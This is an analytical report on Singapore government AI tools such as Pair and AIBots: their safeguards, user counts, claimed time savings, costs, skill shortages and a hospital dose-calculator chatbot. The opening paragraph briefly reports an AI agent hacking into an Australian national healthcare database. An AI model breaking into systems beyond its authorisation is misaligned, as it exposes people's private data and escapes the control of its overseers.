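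GovTech has released a standard on common threats to AI agents and how to secure them, according to Thian. In October 2026, members of Parliament asked about the danger of AI agents after one from OpenAI hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How answered that existing rules cover agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them for systems with more autonomy (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). In November, his colleague Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was working on safeguards and standards with industry, regulators and other countries (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). The authorities also warned the public that month not to give personal AI agents the broad access and trust they would give a human assistant (CNA, *Singapore authorities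 warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents*, 2026).

### Which safeguards have been tested?

| Safeguard | Latest known status | Public evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's clearance and no-logging rules | In use | Official assurances |
| Approval for high-risk AIBots | In use | The rules, but no figures on approvals or refusals |
| Code classification | In use at GovTech; policy for other agencies' code unclear | Chang's account |
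| Prelude | In use; IM8 checks and automatic repairs planned | Engineers' ratings of its comments |
| Revised IM8 | In use | GovTech's account |
| Register of AI agents | In testing in June 2026; wider release planned for later in the year | None yet |
| Formal verification | Under discussion | None yet |

MDDI says that AI tools are tested for safety and accuracy before officers receive them, but it gives no results. For this kind of work, GovTech has built Litmus, which tests AI applications, and Sentinel, which screens prompts sent to LLMs. In August 2026, MDDI (2026) added that agencies assess the risks of their own AI systems within government-wide rules. Agencies may therefore know a good deal about their own tools that isn't public.

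The minister's statement that no agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised AI agent is only partly reassuring, because an attack that nobody noticed would not have been reported. Better evidence comes from the government's bug bounty programme, through which invited outside hackers have found more than 1,000 weaknesses since 2018. That figure covers government systems in general, and Goh did not say whether any were in Pair or AIBots.

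## How widely are the tools used, and what did GovTech learn?

In the abstract for a keynote in July 2023, which GovTech published, Chang asked whether the recent developments in AI were just hype. He answered that AI would succeed only if it was useful and its business model was sustainable. About 63 per cent of public officers now use Pair in a given month. How much time it saves them is much less certain, and its running costs have started to climb.

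### Counting the users

Officials' counts of Pair users sometimes include everyone who has ever tried it and sometimes only regular users. One figure can be twice the other, so the table shows whom each figure covers. It includes a monthly count from *Empowering officers with Pair Chat*, an Open Government Products web page that was online in late 2025.

| Date | Tool | Number | Whom it covers | Source |
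|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Pair | About 4,000 | Registered users | The minister, Puthucheary |
| April 2024 | LaunchPad | More than 3,000 | Monthly active users | Microsoft |
| October 2024 | Pair | 55,000 in 148 agencies | All users; half were "active", with no definition | Chang, reported by Roy Choudhury |
| October 2024 | AIBots | 16,000 in 97 agencies | Active users, with no definition | Chang, reported by Roy Choudhury |
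| May 2025 | Pair | About 100,000 | All users; 50,000 were regular, with no definition | Ministry and minister, reported by Abdullah |
| November 2025 | Pair | About 120,000 (80% of officers) | Everyone who has ever used it | MDDI (2025) |
| Late 2025 | Pair | 78,517 | Monthly active users | Open Government Products |
| June 2026 | Pair | More than 75,000 (over half of officers) | Regular users, with no definition | GovTech, reported by The Star |
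| July to September 2026 | Pair | 94,559 | Monthly active users | Open Government Products |

OGP publishes a report card for each of its products, and the last row comes from one that labels the period only as Q3. Open Government Products' *DGS* (2026), the same quarter's card for the government's open data site, lists the launch of weather radar images. The National Environment Agency's *Weather Radar Images* (2026) has a creation date of 17 August 2026, and no later quarter has ended yet, so the quarter is July to September 2026.

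Some of Pair's early growth came from wider access. In mid-2023 Open Government Products (OGP) was testing Pair with about 5,000 officers, so Pair could hardly have had many more than 4,000 users. According to its product log, OGP opened Pair Chat to all public officers between July and September that year. Schools and SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics, joined in the second quarter of 2024.

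Regular use kept growing after that. Chang's figures for October 2024 imply about 27,500 active users, or 18 per cent of the public service. If the definitions are close enough to compare, the share rose to a third by May 2025 and just over half by late 2025. It reached about 66 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then fell 4 per cent in the third quarter.

That fall of about 4,000 people may mean little. Some officers might have moved to commercial assistants such as Copilot, which GovTech also offers through PlatformAI. Over the same quarter, users' satisfaction with Pair's chat rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5. It may have risen because users liked the new features or because the least satisfied users left.

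Monthly active users is also a generous measure, because it normally includes anyone who used a product at least once in the month. An officer who asks Pair one question counts the same as one who uses it all day. OGP's older report card tracked weekly users instead.

MDDI told Parliament that officers had created more than 20,000 bots on AIBots by November 2025, the newest public figure for the platform. An officer can make a bot in 15 minutes, so many could be abandoned experiments. Chang's older count of active users is better evidence that people use the platform.

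LaunchPad had 3,000 monthly users, about 2 per cent of the public service, which seems reasonable for a site that people visit when they have an idea. It produced more than 400 ideas and 20 prototypes in its first year, according to Microsoft. Appraiser, which began with a polytechnic lecturer's suggestion, had by then written more than 40,000 student testimonials, so at least one idea led to a heavily used tool.

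### Does Pair save 16 hours a month?

Open Government Products (OGP) estimates that Pair saves 75 minutes per task and 1.51 million hours a month. That is 16 hours a month for each active user, or about 13 tasks, which is three a week. Three tasks a week is plausible, but the 75 minutes is harder to believe. OGP writes alongside the estimate that most officers use AI only for basic tasks such as search and rewriting, and rewriting an email rarely takes 75 minutes even without AI.

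Both statements could be true if a few very large tasks pull up the average. Suppose nine officers each save five minutes on an email, while a tenth saves 11 hours and 45 minutes by using Batch Jobs to sort thousands of survey comments. The average saving is then 75 minutes.

OGP does not explain on the card how it makes the estimate or what it counts as a task. It might ask users how long the work would have taken, or assign a typical saving to each kind of request. It has also changed how it expresses the saving. In May 2025 it gave the saving as 49 per cent, according to the copy in Civic Tech Field Guide's *pair chat* (2025).

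The estimated total of hours saved has grown much faster than the number of users. In late 2025 OGP put it at 832,280 hours a month, or 10.6 hours per active user. The 2026 total is 81 per cent higher, with only 20 per cent more users. An outside analyst, mandlcho, in *Why 78,500 Officers Choose Pair Chat Over ChatGPT*, gives a saving of 59 minutes per task for the third quarter of 2025. If that is right, a good part of the growth comes from OGP now crediting more minutes to each task. In the latest quarter, the total and the minutes per task both fell by 7 per cent, so officers must have done about as many tasks as before.

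Agencies have reported much smaller savings from other tools. One of these tools, Social Report Companion, helps case workers at the Ministry of Social and Family Development write reports. According to Chang's article in ETHOS, it saved 163 hours over 4,693 report sections, or about two minutes a section.

The Ministry of Manpower uses Sensemaker to analyse large collections of emails, survey answers and other documents. Roy Choudhury reports that the ministry's chief information officer, Khang Leng Sing, expected it to save 5,000 hours a year. That is about 17 hours a year for each of its roughly 300 users, close to what OGP estimates a Pair user saves every month. Sensemaker does different work from Pair, so the comparison can't prove OGP wrong, but it suggests that OGP's estimate of 75 minutes is high.

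A British trial is a closer comparison for Pair. The Government Digital Service had 20,000 civil servants use Microsoft Copilot in their daily work, and they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the British government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework*. Pair's saving of 16 hours a month is about 46 minutes per working day. Pair may suit its users better than Copilot does, or OGP may count the time saved more generously.

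If OGP's estimate is correct, Pair gives the government as much extra working time as about 9,000 full-time officers would. An increase that large ought to have visible effects, such as shorter backlogs.

OGP could measure the time saved directly with a controlled trial. It could give the same work to two randomly chosen groups of officers, let only one group use Pair, and time both until the work was fit to send, including any time spent checking and correcting Pair's answers. Assessors could then mark the work without knowing which group had produced it, to see whether any time saved came with lower quality. Officers who rely on Pair might object to losing it for a trial, but OGP could test new features this way by releasing them to a random selection of agencies first.

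In October 2024 Chang said that AI had enabled staff on the social ministry's hotlines to handle 40 per cent more calls, which freed 750 hours per person. These two figures may be the same result expressed in two ways, since 750 hours is 40 per cent of a working year of 1,875 hours. A call centre can at least count its calls, but a rise could also have other causes, such as simpler questions.

### What Pair costs

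Officers use Pair for free, so its future depends on whether the government continues to find it worth the money. Open Government Products puts the cost at $10.40 a month per active user, presumably in Singapore dollars. That matches the quarter's total spending of $2.95 million divided by three months and 94,559 users. The older card gave $13.19 per user without saying what period that covered or who counted as a user, so comparing the two figures can't show whether Pair has become cheaper.

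The cost rose by about 41 per cent from $7.39 a quarter earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from infrastructure, which now takes up 76 per cent of the budget. Only eight people worked on Pair in the quarter, and spending on staff fell.

Infrastructure probably includes what suppliers charge for their LLMs. During the quarter, OGP enabled Pair to search the web and officers' SharePoint files, and connected it to Pair Search. Suppliers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, so an answer that draws on web pages or files costs more. The new features may therefore explain part of the increase.

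Even at the higher price, Pair is cheap if it saves officers any appreciable time. If an hour of an officer's time costs the government $35 (an illustrative figure), Pair pays for itself once it saves each active user 18 minutes a month that they put to good use. Pair would still be worth its cost even if OGP's estimate were 50 times too high. But if the cost kept rising by 41 per cent a quarter, it would reach about $41 a month within a year, and OGP would then need better evidence to justify using Pair instead of commercial alternatives.

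### Too few people with the right skills

Chang told Rutkowska that the biggest obstacle to taking AI projects from pilot to full use was a shortage of people with the right skills. In the early days, agencies also had little idea of what AI could do. Some officers knew nothing about it, and some feared it would take their jobs.

GovTech responded with workshops and events, including Prompt Royale, a game-show-style competition. Chang said it puts officers at ease and lets them have fun while they learn to write prompts. The government has since made basic training compulsory. In October 2025 it launched an AI literacy course for every public officer, according to MDDI.

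Training has probably helped officers start using AI, though neither Chang nor MDDI has published results. But if OGP's remark about basic tasks is right, most officers don't yet use AI in their main work. An officer may know how to write a good prompt and still not see how AI could help with a grant assessment or a site inspection. OGP now tries to help by showing officers how others in the same role use Pair.

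The shortage of engineers is harder to fix. The Star reports that GovTech has about 1,600 engineers posted at agencies, including some who maintain systems unrelated to AI. Lending engineers only for the pilot lets GovTech staff more projects, but an agency that had no engineers before the pilot still has none after the handover. If it hires a vendor, it risks the dependence that Chang wants government to escape.

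GovTech was cutting vendor managers in 2026 while looking for engineers, which shows that the shortage is of particular skills. By early November, 36 of the affected officers had left, and 11 of those had found jobs by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Seeks Wider Government Tech Role as 36 GovTech Officers Leave* (2026).

The experiments in Chang's ETHOS article partly test his explanation. Only one of the 21 went into use across government. The other 20 did not necessarily fail, since a tool for social workers, for example, is only needed in its own ministry. One such tool, Social Report Companion, launched in October 2023 after GovTech's team spent about a week with the ministry's officers, and it won an award there.

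Other experiments were still trials when Chang wrote. SkillsFuture Singapore's system analysed customer cases 62.5 times faster than before, and the agency planned to turn it into an official tool. Chang does not report how many of the 21 experiments ended early, or why, so readers can't tell from his article whether a lack of skilled people stopped them.

More recent projects are also taking time. About 600 public servants took part in GovTech's first {build} hackathon in 2025, and by June 2026 some of their ideas had become prototypes and were being trialled. Mark.ly, which helps teachers mark handwritten English, geography and history scripts, was in 18 schools. About 300 students were practising Mandarin, Malay or Tamil with LangBuddy, a talking chatbot. Slow progress does not always mean that engineers are scarce, because a long trial is sensible for software that marks students' work.

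### A chatbot that nurses can maintain

The nurses at KK Women's and Children's Hospital ran into the handover problem before they used Pair. Their first attempt to solve it, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, could not spread because of data protection rules and device restrictions. Thian reports in *What happens when you give frontline workers a government AI platform* that final-year students from Republic Polytechnic then built a version that worked, but the nurses lacked the technical knowledge to maintain it.

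The nurses described what they wanted to Pair in everyday language, had it write the code, and revised the result until they were satisfied. They can now update the chatbot themselves, and they need no server or separate budget. Their experience supports Chang's view that skills are the main obstacle, but also suggests a cheaper remedy than lending engineers, at least for small tools.

The chatbot logged more than 200 conversations in its first two months, or three to four a day. That is modest for a hospital, but the pharmacy division has asked to add its own data, and SingHealth is discussing wider use.

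The dose calculator is the riskier part. A nurse enters a child's weight and gets a dose in seconds, instead of the minutes it took by hand. The tool shows the dose in red if it is too high. Nurses also test the chatbot as they use it and tell the team what to change. These checks would miss some errors. If a nurse typed 12 kg for a child who weighs 21 kg, the dose would be too low and the high-dose warning would not appear. A nurse might also miss that the chatbot's answer came from an outdated protocol.

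Thian gives no error rate and mentions no formal check of the tool, such as a pharmacist comparing its answers with the hospital's protocols on a fixed set of cases. Nurses used to calculate each dose by hand and then double-check it. It is unclear whether they still double-check, and the hospital should make sure they do before other hospitals adopt the tool.
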